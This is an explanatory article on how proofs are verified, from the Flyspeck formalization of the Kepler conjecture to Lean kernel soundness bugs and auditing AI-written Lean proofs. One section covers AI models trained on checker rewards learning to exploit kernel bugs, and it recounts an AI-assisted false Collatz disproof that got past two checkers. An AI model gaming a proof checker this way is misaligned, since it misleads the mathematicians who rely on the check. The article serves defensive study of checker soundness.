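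The panel's verdict supports the strategy and the details the referees sampled. It is weaker evidence about the steps nobody sampled, and "99% certain" was the panel's judgment rather than a measured error rate. Some important parts received little attention. For example, according to Hales, Harrison and colleagues, the referees only glanced at the more than 2,000 lines of Java that listed the tame graphs. If that program had missed a graph, the proof would not have ruled out every possible counterexample.

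The *Annals* published a shorter version in 2005. Its editors had planned to attach a warning that the referees could not check everything, but they left it out. They adopted a general policy for computer-assisted proofs, published on the journal's *Editorial Board* page. Referees check the human part of the proof in the traditional way. The computer part "may not be checked line-by-line", but referees examine what the authors did to prevent errors. The suggested precautions are interval arithmetic against rounding errors, clear code and consistency checks against programming errors, and repeated calculations against computer errors.

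The policy also asks for "surveyable" code, meaning only that an interested person can readily check that the code essentially works as claimed. The Kepler programs were difficult to check even by this looser standard. Hales's part alone had over 50,000 lines in several languages, with many optimizations he had not explained, while the 1990s four-color proof used fewer than 3,000 lines of C. Some of the Kepler computations were hard to locate without the authors' help.

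Other publishers have since asked authors to make checking easier. The American Mathematical Society's *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2017) say that independent researchers should be able to examine all relevant calculations. The London Mathematical Society's *Computer Aided Proofs* (2024) requires authors to make their code available with proper comments. The *Submission Guidelines* of the *Annals* now require authors to declare any use of AI and to describe any idea or proof that came from it, and they allow only humans to be authors. These rules clarify who is responsible for a long computation, but they don't give referees more time to check it.

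### The Flyspeck project

Hales announced in January 2003 that he would produce a formal proof. He named the project Flyspeck, after the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler", and estimated that it would take 20 person-years, which was about right. Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi did most of the work. On August 10, 2014, the Flyspeck team announced that it had finished. The proof scripts, which tell the proof assistant how to construct each proof, come to about half a million lines.

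Many people can share the work of a formal proof, because anyone can prove a lemma once the team has agreed on its exact statement. *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (Adams, 2016) describes how Hales split the main text into about 700 lemmas and offered a cash reward for each. He reran every submission before accepting it, but he didn't need to judge the contributor's mathematical ability or follow the argument.

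The team formalized a revised version of the 1998 proof. When Hales tried to write out the original in more detail, it grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal introduced a simpler way to divide space. Hales rebuilt the proof around it because it made the text much shorter, though it required more cases and longer computations. Steinberger made a similar trade for the four-color theorem, using a longer list of configurations to avoid a delicate argument.

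The nonlinear inequalities were the hardest part to formalize. The team used the proof assistant HOL Light, which derives even the sum of two numbers as a theorem from its basic rules. This is far slower than ordinary arithmetic on a processor. Hales had an ordinary program that could check the inequalities in about ten hours, while the formal version took roughly 5,000 processor-hours, even after Solovyev had optimized it heavily. For example, he used a fast, unverified program to find a good way to divide each range, so that HOL Light had to check only the resulting pieces.

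Hales says at least three groups have checked all parts of the proof: the Flyspeck team, the computer scientist Josef Urban, and an anonymous referee. A second run of the inequalities at Radboud University, on different machines, gave identical results. These repeated checks make it very unlikely that a hardware fault or a missing file affected the result. They are less likely to reveal a flaw in HOL Light itself, because every run would share it.

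### The errors it uncovered

Work on the formal proof led to hundreds of small corrections. Paulson (2015), in *Gap in the original Hales-Ferguson proof of Kepler*, notes that formalizing almost any mathematics exposes small gaps. Most are obvious steps that someone left out, and a few are special cases that everyone overlooked. The published list of corrections to the Kepler proof includes a misplaced decimal point and a constant whose definition was missing from the text.

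The most serious error was in the main estimate, the most technically difficult part of the written argument. Hales and Ferguson simplified a region by sliding a group of balls until the region's boundary became a simple polygon. They had not considered that the sliding balls might bump into another ball first. Hales, Harrison and colleagues needed about thirteen pages to prove that this never happens. The original claim was correct, but its proof was incomplete, and no one had found the gap in three years of seminars.

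This gap also came to light without a proof assistant, when Hales and his colleagues noticed it while writing a more detailed version of the proof to prepare for formalization. Some of Flyspeck's benefit thus came from people having to spell out what they meant, which they could in principle have done without a computer.

The formal work also exposed a bug in the Java program that listed the tame graphs, a program the referees had barely examined. The bug was in code that used symmetry to save time, and it could have left graphs off the list. The original computation never ran the faulty code, so its list was complete, but the bug caused two graphs to go missing from an early draft of the new proof.

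Flyspeck's formal proof doesn't certify the 1998 proof, because it uses a different partition, different inequalities and a different list of graphs. Hales, Adams and colleagues say they can't claim that the 1998 proof or its code is free of errors. Flyspeck established the theorem, and it probably raised confidence in the old proof mainly by showing that the general strategy works.

### The weakest link

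When the project was complete, Hales said the technology "cuts the mathematical referees out of the verification process". Cambridge University Press's *Proving the Kepler Conjecture* says the formal proof "completely resolves the question of whether the proof is valid". The book's claim is slightly too strong, because the proof isn't all in one system.

Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow had used a different proof assistant, Isabelle, to prove that the list of tame graphs is complete. The team translated the statement of this theorem into HOL Light by hand and accepted it there as an assumption. Hales calls this translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". If the HOL Light definition of "tame" were broader than the Isabelle one, the assumption would cover graphs that the Isabelle proof did not, but each half of the proof would still pass its own check.

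The risk seems small because the translation involved no new mathematical reasoning and both systems took their list of graphs from the same file. It would still be better to remove the risk. Freek Wiedijk, John Harrison and Solovyev have worked on bringing the classification into HOL Light, and Solovyev's experiments suggest that checking it there would take about 3,000 hours. When Hales wrote his retrospective, someone still had to confirm that the new translation agreed with the one the team had used.

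Mark Adams, who had helped manage the project, tested another part of the proof. He recorded the basic logical steps behind the main text and replayed them in HOL Zero, a separate proof assistant that he regards as more trustworthy. HOL Zero accepted them and produced the same final theorem with no added axioms. This is stronger evidence than rerunning the original scripts, because HOL Zero would probably reject a faulty step that a flaw in HOL Light had let through.

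Adams also showed why reading the scripts would be a poor substitute. He found a function in Flyspeck's code that someone could misuse to make HOL Light accept any formula as a theorem. To demonstrate this, he altered a few lines of one script and "proved" a false statement in trigonometry. A reader could easily miss the change among hundreds of thousands of lines, but the altered script would fail as soon as someone tried to export its logical steps.

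Hales describes this work as part of a systematic audit. Adams calls it partial because it left out the three large computations, and not independent because he had worked on Flyspeck. A full audit would have to bring the graph classification into the same system as the rest of the proof and combine about 600 separate HOL Light sessions that checked the inequalities. Adams estimated that importing those sessions alone might take a month of processing.

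## How can a small program vouch for a huge computation?

The Flyspeck team didn't have to trust the solver that found the multipliers for its linear programs, because a proof assistant could check them with simple arithmetic. Many larger computations also come with certificates, so people mainly need to trust the simple program that checks the certificate. But even simple programs can have bugs, and in 2026 AI systems became good at finding them.

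### Why checking can be easier than finding

Checking a completed sudoku means looking over 27 rows, columns and boxes, however long the puzzle took to solve. Showing that a puzzle has no solution is harder, because a failed search leaves no completed grid to check. The argument has to cover every way of filling in the grid.

Computer scientists often translate such questions into satisfiability problems. Each variable in the problem is either true or false. A clause lists alternatives, at least one of which must hold, and the question is whether any choice of values satisfies every clause at once. Programs called SAT solvers look for the answer. Take these four clauses:

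1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Two variables allow four combinations of values, and each of the four clauses rules out a different one, so no combination satisfies every clause. Checking every combination works here, but 300 variables would allow more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

A certificate avoids this by listing further clauses that follow from the original ones. The last is the empty clause, which offers no alternatives and so cannot hold. For the four clauses above, the whole certificate is "x" followed by the empty clause. The checker tests each line by assuming it is false and working out what that forces:

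- Suppose x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, but clause 2 forces y to be false. So x must be true, and the checker adds "x" to the list of clauses.
- The empty clause needs no new assumption. Since x is true, clause 3 forces y to be true and clause 4 forces y to be false. So the four clauses cannot all hold.

The checker never has to choose between alternatives, and why the solver picked x doesn't matter. It also rejects bad certificates. If someone submitted the same certificate for clauses 1 to 3 alone, which hold when x and y are both true, the checker would accept "x", find that y must be true, and then reject the last line because it had reached no contradiction.

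### A 200-terabyte proof

The 200-terabyte proof that Avigad describes is a certificate of this kind. It answers whether the positive whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither contains all three numbers of a Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². Ronald Graham offered a $100 prize for the answer. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that such a split is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. Anyone can check a suitable split of the numbers up to 7,824 in a second, so only the impossible case needed the huge proof.

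The encoding has one variable for each number, and the variable is true if the number is in the first group. Each triple gives two clauses. One requires at least one of the triple's numbers to be in the first group, and the other requires at least one to be outside it. The program that writes these clauses has only 19 lines, so a person can check it. The solver then divided the problem into a million parts and took about 35,000 processor-hours, or two days on 800 processor cores.

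Part of the result is easy to follow. The number 7,825 completes two triples, because 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825². Every valid split of the numbers up to 7,824 puts 5,180 and 5,865 in one group and 625 and 7,800 in the other, so 7,825 can't go in either group. But only the computation shows that every valid split separates the two pairs this way.

The published 68-gigabyte certificate records how the solver divided the problem. Someone who downloads it needs about 13,000 processor-hours to regenerate the full proof and another 16,000 to check it, nearly as much in total as the original search took. Checking is easier mainly because the checking program is much simpler than the solver. Heule and colleagues tuned their solver by hand, with constants that cut the estimated running time from 300,000 hours to 35,000. Nobody has to understand those constants to trust the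 result, because a poor choice would only have made the search slower.

Someone might still doubt the checker. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes rechecking the result with a formally verified program. The recheck took 2,608 days of processor time, about five times as long as solving the problem again, but used no more than 67 megabytes of memory. People still had to judge the 19-line translation into clauses for themselves.

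### Two searches that had agreed

A search for a projective plane of order ten shows what can go wrong without certificates. In a projective plane, any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet at exactly one point. The order is one less than the number of points on a line. The plane of order two has seven points and seven lines, and a plane of order ten would have 111 of each. In 1989 Clement Lam, Larry Thiel and Stanley Swiercz finished a computer search for a plane of order ten and found none. A second search, by Roy in 2011, also found none.

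Bright, Cheung and colleagues repeated the search in *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem* (2020), using SAT solvers that produced certificates. They too found no plane, but their intermediate results differed from the earlier ones. At one stage, each search lists partial arrangements of points and lines to try to complete later. Across the 45 cases that mattered, Lam's team had counted 639,624 of these arrangements, and Bright and colleagues counted 639,075.

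The difference is less than 0.1 percent because larger errors nearly cancel. The counts disagree in eight cases. In seven of them, the 1989 count is too high, by 2,631 in total, which may be harmless because listing the same arrangement twice only wastes time. In the other case, the 1989 count is too low by 2,082. If that search really skipped those arrangements, it could have missed a plane. The 2011 total matches neither of the others, and nobody can trace the discrepancies because the code and data from both earlier searches are gone.

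Both searches correctly found that no plane exists. But their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a program that skips some arrangements will usually report the same result as one that tries them all. With a certificate, the checker would reject a proof that left out some arrangements.

Certificates also let Bright and colleagues use complicated software without trusting it. They used a library to recognize when two arrangements are the same apart from the order of their rows and columns. The library supplied the reordering that turned one into the other, so a checker could apply it and compare the results. The main proofs came to about 110 tebibytes (120 terabytes). Checking them took 33,000 processor-hours, more than twice as long as the final search. The result still isn't a full formal proof, because it depends on earlier theorems that nobody had formalized and on unverified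 scripts that set up the clauses.

### Proofs that a program ran correctly

A satisfiability certificate shows that an answer is right, whichever program found it. Cryptographers have developed another kind of certificate, which shows that someone ran a particular program correctly. For example, a company that rents out computers could attach a short proof to each result, and a customer could check it much faster than they could rerun the program.

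To produce such a proof, the company records the state of the machine at each step and encodes the record in polynomials. Certain equations between these polynomials hold only if every step followed the program's rules. The customer can check an equation by testing it at a single point picked at random from 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities. Two different polynomials of degree at most a million can agree at no more than a million points, so the chance of missing a false equation is less than one in 10<sup>32</sup>.

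This only works if the company can't change its polynomials after learning which point the customer will test, so a cryptographic method fixes them in advance. The guarantee therefore assumes that nobody has the computing power or mathematical insight to break that method. It also assumes that the equations describe the machine correctly and that the checking program has no serious bugs.

Even when all this holds, the proof shows only that the program ran as written. It can expose a defective processor or a company that made up its results, but not a mistake in the program itself.

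In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (July 2026) reported a flaw of this kind in OpenVM, a system that produces proofs of execution for ordinary programs. One of its libraries checks equations that many digital signatures depend on. Checking one directly means raising a very large number to a very large power. The library instead accepts some extra numbers from whoever is making the proof and uses them in a test that takes less computation.

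One of these numbers is a scaling factor, which is harmless only if it comes from a restricted set of numbers that the full calculation would turn into 1. The library never checked this, so a dishonest user could choose a factor that made a false equation pass. The proof system was working properly. It would have given a valid proof that the library had run and accepted the equation, even though the equation was false.

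An AI auditing tool found the flaw after more than nine hours, people confirmed it, and OpenVM's developers fixed it. Dahlgren (2026), in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, describes a similar mistake in a system called Miden, where unchecked input would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal money. The same audit produced 95 machine-checked proofs that parts of Miden's core library are correct. Such proofs complement proofs of execution by showing that the program does what it should.

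### How a kernel works

Proof assistants use small checkers for mathematics in general. In Lean, a proof is an expression, and the checker, called the kernel, works out what the expression proves. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q.

To prove "if A and B, then B and A", we can use a function that takes a pair and returns its two parts in the opposite order. The kernel determines that the input contains a proof of A followed by a proof of B, so the output contains a proof of B followed by a proof of A. This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If someone forgot to swap the parts, the output would prove "A and B", and the kernel would reject it.

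Real proofs are far longer, but the kernel treats them the same way. A person, a search program or an AI can write the proof, and the rest of Lean fills in details that the author left out. None of these needs to be reliable, because the kernel checks the finished expression.

Lean can also export the expression so that other programs can check it. This follows the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, that a simple independent program should be able to check a proof. One such program is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language from the one used for Lean's own kernel.

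HOL Light and Isabelle follow another design, which Robin Milner developed in the 1970s for a system called LCF. Theorems are a type of data that only the kernel's functions can create. For instance, one function takes the theorems "if A then B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Any theorem must have come from functions like this, so the system can discard the steps that led to it.

This saves a lot of memory, but it leaves nothing for a second program to check. So to audit Flyspeck, Adams had to record the logical steps while HOL Light was running.

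### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz procedure takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. Repeating the procedure from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and nobody has found an exception.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete disproof in Lean, produced with help from AI. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator and chief architect, explains how it was accepted.

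The problem in Lean's kernel involved inductive types, which are data types defined by listing the ways to build their members. A tree, for instance, might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. This definition is called nested because it uses the type "tree" inside another type, "list". The kernel rewrites a nested definition into a simpler one and checks the result.

Some types have a parameter that their definitions never use. If a nested definition involved such a type, the rewriting dropped the parameter, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. Someone could have put a meaningless expression there and used it to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

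The part of Lean that people normally use would have caught the meaningless expression before it reached the kernel, but Lean also lets users write programs that send definitions straight to the kernel. According to the July release notes for Lean (2026), the bug could be exploited even against comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for judging proofs from untrusted sources.

Nanoda did check the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had a different bug. Some expressions extract one part of a larger structure, and nanoda did not verify that they named the right type of structure. Kumar's disproof put a faulty expression of this kind where Lean's kernel skipped the check, and nanoda wrongly accepted it.

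Jeremy Chen had already reported the bug in nanoda, and it was fixed before anyone reported the one in Lean. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it to Lean's developers, who proposed a fix within an hour.

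Another checker, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel. Carneiro wrote it as a separate program, but its treatment of inductive types was a translation of the official one. Running lean4lean as well would therefore have added little protection against this bug.

### Should a kernel be smaller?

The incident prompted a disagreement over how to build proof assistants. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Paulson, who created Isabelle, argues that Lean's kernel does too much. Inductive types are built into it, so a mistake in the code that handles them can produce a contradiction. People can construct the same types from a few basic principles in set theory, or in the simpler type theory that Isabelle and HOL Light normally use.

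For example, we can define the natural numbers as the smallest set that contains zero and contains n + 1 whenever it contains n. We then have to prove that such a set exists and has the properties we want. Paulson says this work is "like breaking rocks", but it happens outside the kernel. A mistake there makes the proof fail and doesn't introduce a contradiction.

Paulson also thinks that storing proofs for other programs to check wastes memory. He compares it to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had found a false theorem that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted. He concedes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. He recommends that people who care most about soundness use HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, which is a verified version of HOL Light.

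De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, doesn't mention Paulson but defends both independent checkers and stored proofs. De Moura points out that the false disproof needed two unrelated bugs in two programs, and that an up-to-date nanoda would have stopped it. He also rejects a suggestion to restrict the programs that users can run inside Lean, because an attacker could get around the restriction by writing Lean's compiled files directly or by changing the computer's memory. The kernel has to be able to reject a bad proof on its own, in a separate process, which is possible because Lean stores the proof.

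Later evidence strengthens de Moura's case for independent checkers. After the incident, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialized in security to look for other mistakes in Lean's kernel. It found several, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. These were bugs found by searching, rather than false theorems that people had already accepted, so they don't quite contradict Paulson's statement. But they show that a second checker can reject proofs that the official one would accept.

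Paulson still seems right that a smaller kernel would have avoided this bug. But a proof assistant can have a small kernel and also store its proofs, and some work on Lean since July has moved toward that combination. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says that Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels for Lean. Joachim Breitner, who works at the organization that develops Lean, wrote a tool that constructs inductive types of every kind from five basic ones, with proofs that they behave correctly. This is close to what Paulson wanted, although the tool runs alongside Lean's kernel and doesn't replace it.

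The Collatz bug was a mistake in a program, and nobody has shown a flaw in Lean's underlying logic. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate standard set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and how to translate a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large infinite sets. If Lean's logic contained a contradiction, set theory with those axioms would probably contain one too. This is good evidence that the rules are sound, but the kernel could still apply them incorrectly.

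### Checkers that come with proofs

Testing can find bugs in a kernel, but only a proof can rule out all bugs of a given kind. Carneiro has been working on such a proof for lean4lean for several years. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) reports that he had proved parts of the program correct and that the work had already exposed one soundness bug. He had not yet reached the treatment of inductive types, where the Collatz bug was, but De Moura thinks Carneiro would have found it on finishing that part.

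In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that his first idea was a checker that would justify each step as it ran. He asked the AI model Claude to modify nanoda so that it would translate every step into a statement about sets and prove that statement in a small LCF-style kernel. For example, if the checker replaced one expression with another, it would have to prove that both stood for the same set. The modified checker could handle a sizable part of Lean's mathematical library, but the extra proofs made it too slow for practical use.

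He then turned to a checker that people would need to prove correct only once. Claude wrote the checker, con-leche, and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Lean began to include con-leche in October 2026. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, one can interpret all of them as true statements about sets. A contradiction has no such interpretation, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one if it runs as written. De Moura says con-leche checks the whole mathematical library, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

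Users still have to trust that set theory is consistent, because the proof assumes it. Some such assumption is unavoidable, since Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Users also have to trust Lean's official kernel, which checked Con-leche's proof. This is partly circular, since the official kernel is what people were worried about. But a bug in that kernel would only matter here if the proof happened to rely on it, and other checkers can also examine the proof.

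Users must also trust the software that turns con-leche into a running program. A compiler translates the code into machine instructions, and a runtime manages its memory and handles very large numbers. The proof covers con-leche's code but not the compiler or runtime. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) showed that this risk is real a month before con-leche's release. Lean accepted a short, nonsensical proof of the theorem because of a bug in a low-level function for extracting part of a string, not an error in the kernel's logic. The function failed when given an extremely large position in the string, which no ordinary user would enter.

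To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust. A tool called Aeneas helped prove that the new version, con-ron, follows the same checking method. Con-leche and con-ron depend on different compilers and runtimes, so the same bug is unlikely to affect both. De Moura therefore recommends running the two together. Lean now has a command that checks a proof with con-leche, con-ron, nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel. The command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, which could otherwise lead to a wrong answer.

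None of this protects against a defective processor, which could affect every checker run on the same machine. Running the checkers on different machines is an easy remedy for short proofs but takes a lot of computing for long ones. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million lines, and another project has more than 50 million. De Moura says the current way of using external checkers won't work for developments that large.

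### When the author can find the bugs

Gonthier argued that proof checkers can be trusted partly because they process many unrelated proofs, which gives their users many chances to notice errors. This reasoning works well when authors are honest. If a checker wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a billion, someone who makes a few thousand mistakes will almost certainly never trigger the bug.

The argument is much weaker if the author is looking for bugs. Developers often train AI models to write proofs by rewarding them whenever a checker accepts one. If a model exploits a bug even once by chance, the reward makes it more likely to do so again. A capable model may also find bugs deliberately, since it can read the checker's source code. De Moura warns in his slides for *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* that agents trained this way "will exploit every shortcut". *Can you hear the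 shape of a Lean soundness bug* makes a similar argument and offers a bet on it. It adds that a Lean file can run almost any code while Lean is processing it, which gives a dishonest author many ways to try to fool the checker.

So far this is mostly a prediction. Breitner writes that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to, only publicity stunts that made it look that way. But AI can certainly find the bugs. On July 22, three days before Kumar published his AI-assisted disproof, Lean's developers (2026) fixed a separate kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. More fixes followed in August. According to Lean's release notes, some of those bugs would also have affected comparator, unless people used an external checker as well.

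A checker's good record counts for less against an author of this kind, because most of the proofs behind that record came from people who weren't trying to fool it. Using several checkers still helps, since a false proof has to get past all of them. But the Collatz disproof shows that an author can combine unrelated bugs in a single proof, so it isn't safe to multiply the checkers' error rates as if they were independent. A proof that the checker is correct is worth more here, because it covers every possible input, including those that nobody would submit by accident.

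AI also helps people defend the checkers. Selsam's system found bugs that Lean's developers could fix, and Breitner had a verified checker within months. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from Kevin Buzzard's Xena project, concludes that a Lean proof written by an AI is still important evidence, but only after some further tests. As of November 2026, nobody had run those tests systematically on the hundreds of Lean proofs OpenAI had released in October.

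One remaining concern is that the same AI may write both the proof and the checker. Claude wrote con-leche and also produced most of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that con-leche checked in November. If training left Claude with a blind spot, or with a habit of exploiting some feature of Lean, this might affect both the proof and the checker. It therefore helps that nanoda, which Bailey wrote, also accepted the proof (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

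## How do we know that the checked statement is the intended one?

Even a perfect kernel would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, so people have to compare the formal statement with the intended one. For the four-color theorem, this meant reviewing about 140 lines of definitions and axioms. The job grew in 2026, when AI systems produced hundreds of formal proofs that nobody had read.

### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

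According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In his November 2026 post on the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and if a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0.

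Lean accepts these lines as a statement because a statement can make sense and still be false. Since this one is false, Lean would not accept a proof of it. A mistake that makes a statement false therefore tends to be found when someone tries to prove the statement.

A mistake is more dangerous if it leaves the statement true but much too easy to prove. Suppose someone remembers to exclude zero but writes that aⁿ + bⁿ differs from cⁿ for *some* n of at least 3, instead of for *every* such n. This weaker statement has a very short proof. If a³ + b³ = c³, then a and b are both smaller than c, so a⁴ + b⁴ is less than c × (a³ + b³), which is c⁴. So aⁿ + bⁿ differs from cⁿ for n = 3 or for n = 4. Lean would accept this proof, and a careless reader might take it for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

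Definitions can also go wrong without causing an error. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give an example that amounts to defining n as the smallest natural number that is not a sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, because every natural number is the sum of itself and 0. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A direct translation into Lean therefore makes n equal to 0, and Lean will accept proofs about a number that the original text did not define.

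### Buzzard's four tests

Buzzard proposes four questions to ask about a Lean proof, especially one that an AI has written. In brief, they are:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that exact statement, with no extra axioms?
4. Do several independent checkers accept the proof?

Even compiling a large proof can be hard. Anthropic's Claude formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines, and the company asked Buzzard to look at it. According to the Xena post, he put the code in a sandbox, since unknown code could in theory delete his files, and his computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled.

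Extra axioms matter because a file can display the right statement and still prove something weaker. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) gave the example of inconsistent variables placed before a theorem. Lean can carry assumptions from earlier in a file into a later theorem. If those assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, so the theorem is worthless even though its final line looks correct. Rute thought such tricks had been rare, and estimated that each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. To guard against these problems, Comparator takes the statement from a separate file that people have inspected and tests whether the code proves exactly that statement.

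Using several checkers protects against a bug in any one kernel, but not against a mismatch between the formal statement and what people say about it. The website behind Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied the four questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site were stronger than what the files proved.

### The OpenAI manuscripts

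In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model. Three have since been retracted over a sign error, and none of those three came with Lean code. According to the Xena post, 290 of the theorems did come with Lean code, but in about 38 of these cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

OpenAI had never said that it did. The company had only released some Lean code with each paper, and Buzzard's impression is that some formalizations were unfinished at release. One paper, for instance, proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is instead Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard considers impressive. TheHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user who quoted this passage, believes that the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same gap.

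A reader can easily find this kind of mismatch by comparing the two statements. Smaller differences take more work to find. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that many of OpenAI's written and formal versions "diverge in subtle or significant ways". So a reader who learns that one of these papers "has been checked in Lean" still needs to ask which statement Lean checked.

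### Statements that take thousands of lines

Some mathematical claims are hard even to state formally. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, does not yet define everything that the Hodge conjecture refers to. The Xena post describes a formalization that states the conjecture without proving it and needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

The classification of finite simple groups raises the same problem for a finished proof. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the theorem in Lean. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that fix the statement's meaning. These include definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, exceptions that the theorem has to list one by one. When Buzzard wrote about the proof, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

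Buzzard thinks the proof in Axiom's code is the strongest evidence that its statement is correct. As in the Fermat example, if one definition described the wrong group, the list would probably leave out a real simple group, so the classification would be false and nobody could prove it. The proof is good evidence against many mistakes, but it can't rule out a definition that is too broad. A definition that let in groups that don't belong on the list would only make the theorem easier to prove, so someone should still read the 5,600 lines.

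AI could help with that reading, though early results were poor. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean. It had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote the reactions of Lean users, including Jack McCarthy, who examined one book for which Meta had reported formalizing 56 percent of the target statements and concluded that the true figure was zero.

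Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can decide, for every possible text, whether a definition like "the smallest number such that…" refers to anything. This holds even for a program that could solve the halting problem, that is, tell whether any given program will ever stop. So no translator can be right about all of mathematics. But the result concerns an infinite family of definitions, and people can often settle a particular one easily, as with the sum of two natural numbers.

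### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than twenty years of full-time work to read at ten seconds a line. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which the organization developing Lean endorsed. The communities based their "full confidence" on Buzzard's four tests.

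They could move so quickly partly because the statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. The statement is only two lines long. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, ζ. In Mathlib's version, which Sutherland reproduces, if s is a complex number with ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is ½.

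A reader can check this against a textbook. Natural numbers start at zero in Lean, so −2(n + 1) runs through −2, −4, −6 and so on, the "trivial" zeros that the hypothesis leaves out. The statement excludes s = 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, while a function in Lean has to return some value everywhere. The two lines also rely on Mathlib's definitions of the complex numbers and the zeta function. People can test those definitions by deriving familiar facts from them, such as ζ(2) = π²/6.

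Andrew Sutherland of MIT did the remaining checks by computer. He compiled all 175,187 modules of the proof on the day of its release and found no errors. He confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files used in the proof were identical to the official ones, so nobody had changed the definition of the zeta function. The theorem depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. He then exported the proof to a 62-gigabyte file, which the proof checker nanoda checked in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64 threads.

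The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they did not support one kind of data type in the proof, so Sutherland had to use a newer version of con-leche. Lean4lean reached its default time limit in five modules and accepted them once he raised the limit. These were limitations of the checkers, none of which rejected any part of the proof.

To test whether the code proved the intended statement, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains a statement of the Riemann hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two programs, comparator and a comparison mode of con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities also note that the final checks used the exported file, which contains no code that could run and interfere with the checks.

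Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, so Claude took part in both the proof and the audit. This would be a weakness if his were the only audit, but within a day dozens of people had compiled the library themselves and obtained the same exported file, and third parties had contributed more checkers in other programming languages.

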